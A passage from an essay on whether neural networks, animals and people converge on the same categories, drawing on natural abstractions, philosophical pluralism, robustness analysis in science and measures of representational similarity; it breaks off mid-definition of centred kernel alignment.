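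The reply about wings has a good deal of truth in it, and Kulveit had earlier made a similar point. In *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) imagine alien scientists who have digital models of Earth's animals and some of their evolutionary history, but know nothing about our laws of physics. Kulveit and Hadshar guess that the aliens could work out a decent amount of physics from convergent shapes, which would make convergence evidence about the world.

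However, the aliens would have to separate the effects of physics from those of ancestry. Birds, bats and the extinct pterosaurs all fly with modified front limbs. An alien who knew only these animals might conclude that flight requires giving up a pair of legs, but winged insects still have six legs. The alien would learn much more about flight in general from what birds and insects share, which is a light surface that pushes against the air. Convergent wings reflect both physics and the bodies the flying animals started with, and it takes a wide range of starting points to separate the two.

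The argument from universal pressures has a similar weakness. Squid are under pressure to save energy just as fish are, yet they swim less efficiently. Every learner may need to predict efficiently, but that need alone doesn't determine which of several workable abstractions it will reach.

### What today's networks have in common

Current networks are developed in similar ways. Nearly all learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes each adjustable number slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors. Most belong to a few families of architecture. The vision networks that Huh and colleagues compared, for example, were all convolutional networks or transformers. Developers also try out their designs on the same *benchmarks*, standard tests with published scores, and build on whatever scores well. Any of these similarities could make networks resemble one another, and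 that resemblance would tell us little about the world.

Kulveit and Hadshar warn that a widespread feature need not be a convergent one. Many animals have hooves because they inherited them from a common ancestor, which shows that hooves do no great harm but not that they are uniquely useful. Networks can similarly inherit categories if developers build them by retraining a single earlier network. Networks that start from separate random numbers inherit only a design and a training method. Biologists originally used "parallelism" for similarities between close relatives and "convergence" for similarities between distant ones. Agreement between two transformers looks more like parallelism, although *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* describes the distinction between the two terms as contentious.

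Networks do have one great advantage over animals as evidence, because researchers can repeat a network's training as often as their computing resources allow, with any change they like. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount et al., 2018) recounts that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed replaying the tape of life to see whether the living world we know would evolve again, but regretted that nobody could do it.

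Architecture may matter less than one would think. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI employee who had trained many generative models and concluded that almost all sufficiently large models converge to the same point if trained on the same data for long enough. This is an informal impression, not a controlled comparison, but if it is right, shared data explain more of the agreement than shared architecture does.

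Similar learners might also form the same categories because they measure similarity in the same way. A commenter on Kulveit's essay observed that colours can be close together in one colour system and far apart in another. For example, two greys with red, green and blue values of (101, 100, 100) and (100, 101, 100) are almost identical, but by hue one is a red and the other a green, a third of the colour circle apart. If categories are clusters of similar things, natural categories require a natural measure of similarity, but learners of one kind could share a measure by accident.

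Another commenter replied that research on natural abstractions relies on information theory, which avoids choosing a system of description. This commenter generated dots from two groups and distorted the picture until no clusters were visible, but one could still recover the two groups from the data. This largely answers the objection about descriptions, but Wentworth and Lorell's theorem still requires both reasoners to divide the world into the same parts, and similar learners could share that division by accident too.

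### Classifiers that take in several resolutions

Kulveit illustrates contingency mainly with *adversarial examples* from image classification. These are pictures that someone has altered, usually so slightly that a person barely notices, to make a network misclassify them. A network that recognises ordinary photographs of apples may confidently label an altered one a toaster. People and the network agree on ordinary photographs even though their categories of "apple" are not quite the same.

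Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, note that an adversarial alteration designed to fool one network often fools others, including networks with different architectures, but doesn't fool people to a comparable degree. Networks therefore share something that people lack, as we would expect if some of their agreement comes from being similar learners. This isn't conclusive, because the alterations could still exploit a real regularity in photographs that human eyes miss.

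Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspected that part of the difference lies in how people look at things. Our eyes move constantly and see an object at many distances and degrees of blur, while a classifier usually receives one sharp, still picture. They took a convolutional network that others had trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on two standard sets of tiny pictures, one with ten categories and one with a hundred. They gave the network each picture as a stack of four versions, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, with small random shifts and noise. In some versions of the system they also combined predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an alteration that makes the last layer's prediction wrong leaves most of the earlier ones unaffected.

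They then allowed each pixel to change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%. Changes within this limit reduced the accuracy of the averaged output of ten ordinary networks to about zero.

| System | Accuracy on altered pictures, ten categories | Accuracy on altered pictures, a hundred categories |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions | 41% | 25% |
| Several resolutions, with layers combined | 53% | 46% |
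| Three such systems combined | 72% | 48% |

These figures were much too favourable. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a corrected independent test that reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% with ten categories and from 48% to 14% with a hundred.

Kulveit is more interested in the kind of mistake the new networks make. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the alteration adds a dark contour and reuses the white of the cloud as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it colours the elephant green and adds spikes. He concludes that learners trained on internet images converge on the human-like category of mountain, but that this depends on an architecture that has to cope with several scales. He worries that a language model's concept of goodness might likewise match ours in ordinary cases but diverge from it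 under strong optimisation.

The pictures of the mountain and the dinosaur are weaker evidence than they seem. Fort and Lakshminarayanan made them with alterations of up to 128/255, sixteen times the usual limit, and one would expect changes that large to be visible. In a fairer comparison, they started from a plain grey square and altered it until a network assigned it to a chosen category. Their network produced recognisable apples, while an ordinary one produced patterns that looked like noise.

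There is less evidence about small alterations. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two pictures altered within the usual limit. Most of the audience made the same mistakes as the network, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. This is weak evidence, because there were only two pictures and the audience chose from a short list of categories. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the alterations in their test were interpretable, but others did not seem to be.

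Another result in the original paper makes the role of architecture less clear. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also obtained recognisable images from ordinary classifiers by building up the alteration at many resolutions at once, with added noise and random shifts. The ordinary networks must already have learned much of what makes something look like a mountain to us. They may differ from the new network mainly in accepting many other patterns as mountains too. If so, a network can learn a loose version of the category without any special design, and only a strict version that excludes those other patterns depends on how the network takes in images.

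The experiment also arguably changed the network's input more than its architecture. The only changes to the wiring were a new output layer and a wider first layer to accept the stack of pictures. People may depend on their input in a similar way. In a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, adversarial examples partly fooled people who saw them only very briefly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan speculate that a brief glimpse gives a person only one or a few views, much as an ordinary classifier has.

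## The view that categories depend on the senses and needs of the learner

*Pluralists* think there are many good ways to divide up the world, and that a learner's senses and needs determine which it uses. On this view, people agree about categories because they have similar eyes and needs, and very different learners have no single set of categories to converge on. For example, a network that receives each picture at several resolutions seems to have a slightly different category of mountain from one that receives a single sharp copy. Animals differ far more than those two networks do, in both their senses and their needs.

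### Perceiving and acting

In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934) used the word *Umwelt* for the world of a particular animal, meaning everything it perceives and every effect it produces. His best-known example is the tick. The female tick has no eyes and cannot hear. She waits on a twig until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals produce. She then lets go, feels whether she has landed on something warm, and searches for a hairless spot to feed. Von Uexküll compared her selection of these few cues to a gourmet picking only the raisins out of a cake.

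Senses also limit how finely an animal can divide what it perceives. If light from two things falls on the same light-sensitive element of an eye, the animal sees them in the same place, so a fly must see the world much more coarsely than we do. Touch has similar limits. On the nape of the neck, people can feel two compass points a little over a centimetre apart as separate, but the points seem to merge as the experimenter moves them down the back.

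Von Uexküll's conclusion that living things do not all inhabit one world goes further than his example of the tick supports. Butyric acid is there whether or not an animal can smell it, and on his account the tick detects dogs, deer and people alike by this one smell. The tick's category comes close to the zoologist's category of mammals, although the tick knows nothing of fur or milk. The two categories probably differ slightly, since the tick would presumably treat a warm cloth soaked in the acid as a mammal.

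The psychologist James Gibson put more emphasis on action. *Back into Plato's Cave* summarises his 1979 proposal as the idea that what an organism can do in its environment shapes its perception. A water strider, for instance, can walk on the surface of a pond, but a person would fall through it. Whether the surface will bear an animal's weight is a physical fact about both the pond and the animal, so a category like "things I can walk on" can differ between animals without any of them being wrong.

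### Dupré's many real classifications

The philosopher John Dupré treats pluralism as a claim about the world itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains that his *promiscuous realism* holds that there are countless ways of sorting things into kinds, that these often cut across one another, and that different ones suit different interests. For example, most people would call calla lilies and canna lilies "lilies", but neither belongs to the botanists' genus *Lilium*. Dupré considers both the everyday and the botanical classification legitimate. Biologists also have several methods of dividing organisms into species, and Dupré thinks more than one is sound.

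This view differs from *conventionalism*, which holds that people create the divisions. Someone who groups flowers by their appearance is using properties that the flowers really have. Facts about the world can also show that a category is mistaken. For example, the name "jade" covers two minerals, though many people might suppose it is one.

Chemical elements are a hard case for Dupré. A chlorine atom has 17 protons and an argon atom has 18, and no atom can have a number in between. It is hard to think of an interest that would justify drawing the border between the two elements anywhere else. A pluralist could reply that cooks have little use for this border, but cooks can ignore it without drawing a different one.

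### The ugly duckling theorem

Pluralists can also draw on a theorem Satosi Watanabe published in 1969 about the idea that things are similar if they share many properties. He named it after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling because it seems to imply that a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

Any property divides two swans, a duckling and a teapot into those that have it and those that don't, so we can treat each possible property as a group of objects. Each object is either in the group or out of it, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible groups, including the empty one and the one that contains all four objects.

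The two swans share four of these groups: the swans alone, the swans with the duckling, the swans with the teapot, and all four objects. The first swan and the teapot also share four: those two alone, those two with the second swan, those two with the duckling, and all four objects. Every pair shares the same number, because each of the other two objects can be either in or out of a group that contains the pair. With *n* objects, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ groups.

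Ben Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, turns this into a measure of resemblance by dividing the number of properties that two things share by the number that at least one of them has. Any two of our objects share four properties, and each has four that the other lacks. Their resemblance is therefore 4/12, or one third, and it is the same for any finite number of objects.

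The same thing happens in the toy world of eight objects. Measuring similarity by counting how many of shape, heat and sound two objects have in common works only because we leave out properties like "round if hot and square if cold". If we count all 256 possible groups as properties, every pair of objects shares 64.

Nelson Goodman, who invented "grue", made the same calculation and came to distrust similarity altogether. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, quote him calling it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". Goodman thought similarity, like motion, needs a frame of reference, so we have to specify in what respect two things are similar. If stripes counted for enough, a zebra would resemble a barber's pole more than a horse. He preferred the term "relevant" kinds to "natural" kinds, because "natural" suggests that some kinds have absolute priority, when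 they may only be habitual or devised for a new purpose. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, thinks he was right.

The *no-free-lunch theorem* extends the problem from similarity to learning. Suppose one of the 16 groups is the category a learner has to find. An experimenter tells the learner whether each of three objects belongs to it, and the learner has to guess about the fourth. Exactly two groups fit whatever the experimenter has said, one with the fourth object and one without it, so every method of guessing is right half the time when averaged over all 16 groups. In general, if every possible pattern is equally likely, no learner does better than chance on cases it hasn't seen. To do better, a learner needs an inductive bias that suits the patterns that actually occur.

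### Where the weights come from

We can put the pluralist argument like this:

1. Things are more or less similar only if some properties count for more than others.
2. The learner supplies those weights.
3. Categories are groups of similar things, so categories come from the learner.

Blumson points out that we still need weights if we count only genuine properties and exclude ones like "is either a swan or a teapot", because this amounts to giving genuine properties a weight of one and all others a weight of zero. It is also hard to say which properties are genuine. If we count only the most specific ones, different things have nothing in common. The philosopher David Armstrong allowed properties joined by "and" but not by "or". But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or both red and round", so it is itself an "or" property if all the parts of that phrase are properties. Blumson argues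 that under Armstrong's rules each thing ends up with only one property. He doesn't show that every such theory fails, but the need for weights seems well supported.

The claim that the learner supplies the weights is much less secure. Goodman understood the weights as degrees of importance to us, while the philosopher David Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others. The theorem is compatible with both views. Blumson proposes rules that should hold on either view, for example that "red and round" should count for at least as much as "red". But such rules give us no reason to prefer "green" to "grue". Each combines two narrower properties in the same way, one for things observed before 2050 and one for the rest, so any reason for preferring "green" must come from outside logic.

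W. V. Quine suggested that evolution partly explains why learners find some things more alike than others. In a passage quoted in *Natural kind*, he observes that an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some such sense of similarity, it could never form a habit. In another passage, included in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he attributes this sense to natural selection to the extent that it fits the regularities of nature and leads to successful predictions. He adds that science gradually replaces it with more objective standards.

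If Quine is right, the world helped shape the weights in the learner, which partly undermines the pluralist argument. But natural selection favors survival and reproduction, and the tick manages both while ignoring nearly everything around her, so we should expect inherited weights to reflect an animal's needs as well as the world. The same seems to be true of weights that people learn. *Second Order Induction* cites experiments in which people weighted features differently for different tasks and learned the weights that gave the best results in each. The best weights depended on the objects as well as on the task, which determined what counted as a good result.

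Richard Boyd's account of kinds gives the world a larger role. For Boyd, a kind is a cluster of properties that occur together because some cause keeps them together. Swans have feathers, beaks and wings because they inherited all three from the same ancestors, so an animal with feathers almost certainly has a beak. The ugly duckling theorem leaves this out, because it counts every possible group regardless of which properties occur together in practice. Boyd's account gives us a reason, independent of our interests, to weight feathers heavily.

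But different causes can put the same thing into different clusters. Living in water helps to explain why dolphins are shaped like sharks, while ancestry explains why they have lungs and produce milk, as cows do. A learner that has to predict how an animal swims should group dolphins with sharks, and one that has to predict how it feeds its young should group them with cows. Boyd's causes rule out arbitrary groups such as the swan and the teapot, but they still leave more than one real classification to choose from, as Dupré described.

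### Dependence and coordinates

Another reply to the pluralist argument doesn't rely on similarity. Statistical dependence between two variables doesn't change if we relabel the values of either one, provided that different values get different labels. If taller people tend to have longer feet, the dependence is equally strong whether we record height in inches, centimetres or arbitrary code words. A learner could therefore look for whatever explains the dependence, as in the theory of natural latents, without first deciding which heights are similar.

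This is a good answer to worries about units and scales, but it takes for granted which variables we start with. If the earlier pair of coins, which land the same way up 80% of the time, are both fair, then learning how the first landed gives us about 0.28 bits of information about the second. We can also describe the same events by how the first coin landed and whether the two coins matched. This loses no information, since we can work out how the second coin landed from those two facts. But the chance of a match is 80% however the first coin landed, so the new variables are independent and there is no dependence left to explain.

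"Matched", like "grue", looks contrived only to someone who starts with the ordinary vocabulary. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats grue and the ugly duckling as examples of the same type of relativity and proves a general theorem that covers both.

A defender of natural categories can reply that the coins are in different places, and that nobody can tell whether they match by looking at only one. This reply seems strong to me for coins, gears and regions of gas, because their separation in space does not depend on who is looking. It is weaker for the hue and brightness of a single patch of light, which are in the same place.

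The pluralist conclusion is therefore too strong. Whether a learner attends to colour may depend on its needs, but once it does, the world determines that a black swan doesn't belong with the white ones. It is more defensible to say that the world allows a limited number of useful classifications, and that the learner's senses and needs determine which of them it uses.

### What pluralists should expect

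Pluralists and their critics both expect a learner to lack a category if its sensor provides no information about it, so a fair test of pluralism needs two sensors that both provide the relevant information but make different features prominent. For example, a photograph and a depth map, which records the distance to each visible point, both contain enough information to distinguish a mug from a bowl. Pluralists should expect networks trained on photographs to have some different category boundaries from networks trained on depth maps. If the boundaries are the same, the structure of the world is the better explanation for them.

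Changing the objective while keeping the sensor and the data fixed tests the role of needs. Pluralists should be able to say in advance how the categories will change, for example that a network will group dolphins more closely with sharks when it has to predict how animals swim. The colour experiment by de Vries and colleagues fits this, since the human-like division of hues depended on the network's task. Agreement between learners with different objectives counts against pluralism only if the objectives don't require the same information. A predator and its prey both need to detect solid obstacles, so a pluralist would expect them to share that category.

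Supporters of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, such as Huh and colleagues, expect differences between networks to shrink as the networks grow. Pluralists expect the differences to persist for as long as the networks have different sensors and objectives. The pluralist prediction is harder to test with a network that has many tasks, because it may learn several classifications and use different ones for different tasks.

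Conventionalism and Dupré's pluralism lead to different expectations about new cases. If an experimenter sorts photographs of flowers into two piles at random, a large network may memorise the piles, but it will have no basis for sorting a new photograph. If Dupré is right, a network should be able to extend both the everyday category of lilies and the botanists' genus to flowers it has never seen, even though the two categories conflict.

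## When agreement among different learners counts as evidence

When dozens of networks group dogs with wolves, they may do so because dogs resemble wolves, because the networks have similar designs, or because people gave them similar tasks. Scientists face this problem whenever several methods give the same result, since the methods may be right or may share a fault. The usual remedy is to vary the methods and test whether the result persists, which philosophers of science call *robustness analysis*. They developed it mainly for mathematical models and laboratory experiments, but most of their arguments also apply to artificial learners.

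### Independent lies

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) explains that a faithful model of an ecosystem might need a hundred equations that nobody could solve, so every usable model contains false simplifications. A modeller therefore can't be sure whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. The biologist Richard Levins recommended treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share one biological assumption, an approach he summarised as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If the models all lead to similar results, those results probably don't depend on any one simplification.

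One of Levins's examples is the claim that species evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. Three models supported this claim. The first had two distinct environments and the second had a continuous range of them. Both ignored genetics, so Levins added a third with a simple genetic system.

Another example shows how agreement can mislead. In a standard equation for population growth,

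d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*,

In the logistic equation, *x* is the size of the population, *r* is its rate of increase and *K* is the number that the environment can support. The equation implies that species with a high *r* have smaller populations on average. A rather different model, with many predators and prey and no *K*, gave the same result. But in both models a high *r* also makes an overgrown population crash faster, an effect that nobody intended *r* to represent. If we subtract a term *px* for animals killed by outside predators, the result reverses. The population settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), so with *K* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.1, it is 500 when *r* is 0.2 and 800 when *r* is 0.5.

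### Independent means of detection

The philosopher William Wimsatt applied the idea to anything that can detect something, including senses, instruments and experiments. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) describes four steps: examining several independent ways of reaching a result, looking for what stays the same, finding how far conditions can vary before it changes, and explaining any failures. We do something similar when we look at a table and feel it. Its edges are in roughly the same place both ways, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way.

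If each of *m* methods is wrong with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them are wrong is *p*ᵐ. Three independent methods that each fail 20% of the time will all fail only 0.8% of the time. Agreement among quite unreliable learners could therefore be strong evidence, but the calculation doesn't apply when their errors are correlated, as those of language models often are.

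Wimsatt also uses robustness to explain the distinction seventeenth-century philosophers drew between properties that belong to objects themselves, such as shape and size, and properties that are partly in us, such as colour and taste. Wimsatt notes that we can detect shape by sight and touch but colour only by sight. This is not a reliable test of what is real, because we can detect which wavelengths a tomato reflects with a spectrometer as well as by sight. The border between red and orange is a better candidate for something that exists only in us.

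Wimsatt warns that robustness is an illusion when the methods are not really independent. In the 1970s most biologists doubted that group selection, natural selection among whole groups of animals, had much effect on evolution. Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection, and almost all implied that it would matter only in rare circumstances. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to the idea and others sceptical, so their agreement looked impressive. Yet in Wade's experiments with flour beetles, group selection was often strong enough to overwhelm opposing selection among individuals.

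Wade then found five unrealistic assumptions that were common in the models. Every model made at least three of them and five models made all five, and each assumption by itself weakened group selection. One assumption was that groups could differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they produced new groups. Wimsatt blames a shared habit of thinking of groups as mere collections of individuals. The 162 vision networks that Mahner and colleagues compared could have a similar problem. Many teams with different aims built the networks, but that is little protection if all the teams took the same things for granted.

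### The objection from shared assumptions

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, attacked the logic of treating agreement among models as evidence. If we know that one of several models is true, and all of them imply a result, then the result is true. But if we know that all of them are false, or don't know whether any of them is true, their agreement doesn't prove the result. They added that models which must share a biological assumption can't be independent of one another, so their agreement may reflect only that assumption.

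Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that finding out what follows from the shared part is the purpose of the method. A model is not simply true or false, since it has a core *C* that may be true and a variable part *V* that the modeller adds for convenience. Suppose *C* implies the result *R* when combined with *V*₁, with *V*₂, and so on:

(*C* and *V*₁) or (*C* and *V*₂) or … = *C* and (*V*₁ or *V*₂ or …) ⇒ *R*

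If the variable parts cover every admissible possibility, one of them must hold, so *C* alone implies *R*. If they cover only some, a wider range gives us more confidence that *C* implies *R*. We can find out whether *C* is true only by observation.

This is a good reply for ecologists, who write down the core themselves. It helps less when comparing networks, because their core is everything they have in common, known or unknown. That includes the structure of the world as it appears in their data, but it may also include human photographers, gradient descent and the usual benchmarks. When many architectures yield the same category, we learn that something in the core produces it, but not which part.

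In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2006) responded to Orzack and Sober by emphasising the step of finding that part. On this account, the modeller looks for the common structure behind a robust result and states the finding as a conditional. A favourite example is the Volterra principle. All else being equal, if a predator and its prey limit each other's numbers in a certain way, a poison that kills both will leave more prey and fewer predators. The principle holds in many different models, but one has to study real animals to find out whether they limit each other in that way. A comparable finding about networks might be that any learner that has to predict photographs taken by people will form a category of dogs. That finding would not establish whether a learner with other data would form one.

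Some critics think even this claim is too strong. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, argue that philosophers have greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis, and that it is better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. Odenbaugh, in *Robustness Redux*, adds a dilemma about replacing one doubtful assumption with another. If the new assumption is true, the modeller could have relied on it from the start, without robustness. If it is also an idealisation, the modeller has only replaced one falsehood with another.

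Climate science has a similar dispute. Elisabeth Lloyd points to fourteen climate models that all treat rising greenhouse gas concentrations as a key cause of warming, and argues that their agreement helps show that the gases cause warming in the real world. The philosopher Wendy Parker was more cautious about forecasts, concluding in 2011 that agreement among the climate models of the time was not enough to show that an interesting prediction about the future climate was likely to be true. Neither thought the case for human-caused warming depended on agreement between models alone.

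The critics' arguments are weaker against experiments with networks than against purely mathematical models. Training a network on a new kind of data adds new observations, unless the data come from a simulation, whereas deriving a result from a second false assumption adds none. The dilemma also seems less serious. Every network has some architecture and some objective, so none is free of every suspect influence, and no single ideal learner is available. But a replacement architecture is useful, even if it isn't neutral, as long as it would probably not have produced the same category by itself.

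### Eliminating rival explanations

It is hard to say how different the methods have to be. Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) examines this question using the history of Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He thought the unusual shape and size of that plant's pollen might be the cause, so he tried other plants, and their pollen moved too. To test whether the motion came from a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in organic matter, he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. The physicist Jean Perrin eventually argued that the only remaining explanation was invisible movement within the liquid, as Einstein's work of 1905 implied.

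Brown's experiments were not independent in any ordinary sense, since pollen and powdered stone both floated in water under the same microscope, and a draught or a faulty lens could have spoiled both experiments. But only the pollen came from a living thing, and that was the one difference that mattered for testing a vital force. Schupbach concludes that a new method adds useful diversity if we should expect the same result again under the favoured explanation, but a different result under a rival that earlier methods had not ruled out.

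Two networks that are identical except for their training data can be more informative than a hundred that differ in many ways but all learned from the internet. Adding another web-trained network to the hundred doesn't test whether they agree only because they learned from similar data.

The approach has a weakness, because researchers can only set out to eliminate rival explanations they have thought of. Before Wade's experiments, nobody seems to have suspected that shared assumptions explained the agreement about group selection. Choosing learners that are very different overall, and not just in the ways already suspected of mattering, gives some protection against explanations nobody has considered.

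### A worked example

Suppose there are only two explanations of why networks form a certain category. On the *world hypothesis*, the category reflects a division in the world, and any capable learner has a 0.8 probability of forming it. On the *data hypothesis*, the category exists only in material people produced, and a learner trained on that material also has a 0.8 probability of forming it. We give each hypothesis a prior probability of 0.5.

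Ten more networks trained on web data all form the category. The probability of this is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, under either hypothesis. Because the result is equally likely under both, the probability of the world hypothesis is still 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if a thousand more such networks formed the category.

Now someone trains a network on data that people had no part in making or selecting. The world hypothesis still gives a probability of 0.8. The data hypothesis gives only 0.1, to allow for the network's hitting on the category by luck. If the network forms the category, Bayes' rule gives

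*P*(world | success) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

If it fails, the probability of that result is 0.2 under the world hypothesis and 0.9 under the alternative, so the probability of the world hypothesis falls to about 0.18. Either result from one learner of the right kind changes that probability substantially, whereas adding ten of the wrong kind left it unchanged.

Schupbach uses a measure of explanatory power that makes the same contrast. For a hypothesis *h* and a result *e*, it is

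[*P*(*h* | *e*) − *P*(*h* | not *e*)] / [*P*(*h* | *e*) + *P*(*h* | not *e*)],

which ranges from −1 to 1. The world hypothesis explains the new network's success with a power of 0.66, and the data hypothesis would have explained its failure with a power of 0.76. For another web-trained network, both hypotheses have a power of zero whatever happens.

The example is heavily simplified. It treats forming a category as all-or-nothing, although similarity between networks comes in degrees. It assumes that the web-trained networks' results are independent of one another given either hypothesis. It also treats the hypotheses as mutually exclusive, but people may have put a category into their data because it exists in the world. The data hypothesis must therefore be that the category exists *only* in human material.

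The figure of 0.1 matters most. If people influenced the supposedly independent data, perhaps by choosing where to point the cameras, the probability of success under the data hypothesis might be 0.4. A success would then raise the probability of the world hypothesis only to 0.67.

Suppose there is a third explanation, that a common architecture might produce the category from almost any data, again with a probability of 0.8, and that all three explanations start at one third. If a network with that architecture forms the category without human data, the data hypothesis falls to about 0.06, while the world and architecture hypotheses each rise to about 0.47 because the result is equally probable under both. If a network with a different architecture then forms the category, also without human data, and that result had a probability of 0.1 under both the data and architecture hypotheses, the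 world hypothesis rises to about 0.88.

### The main rivals

Each rival explanation calls for a different experiment.

| What might explain the agreement | How it would do so | What variation would eliminate it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | People chose what to photograph, describe or label | Train on data that people neither made nor selected |
| Shared objective | The same task rewards the same distinctions | Keep the data and architecture, and train on tasks that need different information |
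| Shared architecture | Similar wiring favours the same features | Train very different architectures on the same data with the same objective |
| Shared sensor | The sensor makes the same features prominent | Record the same scenes with sensors that carry the relevant information in another form, such as depth maps |
| Similarity measure | The score is high for unrelated representations too | Use several measures, and compare each score with its null baseline |
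| Evolved bias | Animals inherit a preference for the category | Raise newborn animals in altered surroundings, and train networks without the inherited preference in copies of them |

Changing one factor at a time can mislead, because two factors can each be enough to produce the same result. If either human data or the usual architecture would produce the category, removing only one of them will make no difference, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that neither matters. The experimenter has to remove both at once to detect this. Small design choices can also matter, as they did when networks trained to navigate developed something like grid cells, the brain cells that fire at regularly spaced places.

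The similarity measure needs a different kind of check, because it affects how we detect agreement, not what the networks learn. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, whose 1959 paper Wimsatt discusses, wanted evidence that different tests of the same trait agree, and that they don't agree merely because they are insensitive to what they are meant to measure. Two thermometers stuck at 20 degrees agree perfectly, whatever the temperature. An experimenter could test the networks on some arbitrary groupings of objects alongside the categories of interest, such as dogs. If the networks seemed to agree about the arbitrary groupings as well, their agreement about dogs would mean very little.

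An evolved bias is a rival explanation for agreement mainly when the learners include animals or people. Networks have no ancestors, so if one forms the same category from an animal's own visual experience, an inherited bias isn't necessary to form it. The network's designers may still have unintentionally given it a similar bias, for instance by modeling its connections on the visual system.

### What disagreement shows

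Early electron microscope pictures of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure that biologists named the mesosome. Researchers later found it only when they had prepared the samples in certain ways, and concluded that the preparation had created it. Similarly, a category that appears in one family of networks but not in others might be a product of those networks rather than a feature of the world.

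Or it might be more like Deimos, one of the two moons of Mars. Wimsatt recounts that scientists combined many satellite pictures of Mars so that fixed features would stand out and random noise would average away. Deimos disappeared too, because it was never in the same place twice. The scientists knew it was there, so they could adjust the program to recover it. Keeping only the categories that all learners share could lose something real in the same way, as with shape and sound in the toy world of eight objects.

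Wimsatt thinks mismatches between detectors can be more useful than matches if we know enough about the detectors. If two detectors give different readings of the same thing, the difference must come from how each one interacts with it, so we can learn about the detectors as well as the thing. We can investigate such differences directly in networks. If a network that receives only still pictures has no category of liquids, we can give it video and see whether the category appears. We can also train a larger network on the same data if a small one fails to form the category.

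Missing sensors and weak learners are therefore legitimate explanations of failure, but allowing for them weakens only the evidence from failures. Suppose the earlier network without human data had an even chance, on either hypothesis, of being incapable of forming the category because it lacked a sensor or was too small. The probabilities of success would halve to 0.4 and 0.05. A success would still raise the probability of the world hypothesis to 0.89, because the ratio would still be eight to one, but a failure would lower it only to 0.39 instead of 0.18.

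Researchers can make failure informative again by checking beforehand that the learner is capable. They could test whether a simple classifier, trained with labels, can find the category in the raw data, and whether the learner forms other categories of similar difficulty. The checks should come first because someone who calls a network too weak only after it fails, but accepts successes from equally weak ones, will gather support for the world hypothesis whether or not it is true.

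A dispute on the web forum LessWrong concerned this problem. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis told a sceptic that its most important part is the claim that the same information is available in many places in the environment, not the claim that minds will converge. The sceptic complained that defenders readily agreed that many systems don't converge on the same abstractions, then moved on to another part of the hypothesis, even though convergence is one of its published claims. The sceptic asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis if systems that don't converge did not.

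The defender replied that convergence is claimed only for systems that meet certain mathematical conditions, roughly those that optimise something. The defender accepted that it would be evidence against the hypothesis if different AI systems did not converge when compared in terms of natural latents, but also thought that the hypothesis was true under some restricted set of assumptions, and that the open question was how restricted.

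The sceptic seems to have the stronger argument, although the defender did name a possible refutation. Abstractability could be true even if convergence were false, so a defender who retreats to claims about the environment keeps abstractability but gives up convergence. The broad class of systems that optimise something also presumably includes bees and people, so disagreement between animals should count as evidence too, provided they receive the same information. If defenders exclude each kind of learner that disagrees, the hypothesis will avoid refutation but predict less each time.

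A defender could avoid this by fixing the terms before the experiment. For mugs and bowls, the prediction might cover all networks above a certain size that learn from either photographs or depth maps, provided a simple classifier has already found both categories in both kinds of data. The defender would also state how many objects the two groups of networks may sort differently before the prediction fails.

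## How similarity between networks is measured, and what inflates it

Predicting that two groups of networks will agree requires choosing a measure of agreement, and different measures can give very different results for the same two networks. The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only the items closest to each other, while two older measures compare every pair of items. All three scores can rise for reasons unrelated to what the networks have learned.

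### Three measures applied to one pair of networks

*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. The experimenter measures the distance between every pair of items in network A's representation, does the same for network B, and checks whether the two networks put the pairs in the same order from closest to farthest:

RSA = ρ(*D*_A, *D*_B)

where *D*_A and *D*_B are the two lists of distances and ρ is their rank correlation. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

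*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, uses inner products instead of distances. The experimenter first subtracts the average representation from each item's representation. If *K*_A(*i*, *j*) is then the inner product of items *i* and *j* in network A, and *K*_B(*i*, *j*) the same for B,

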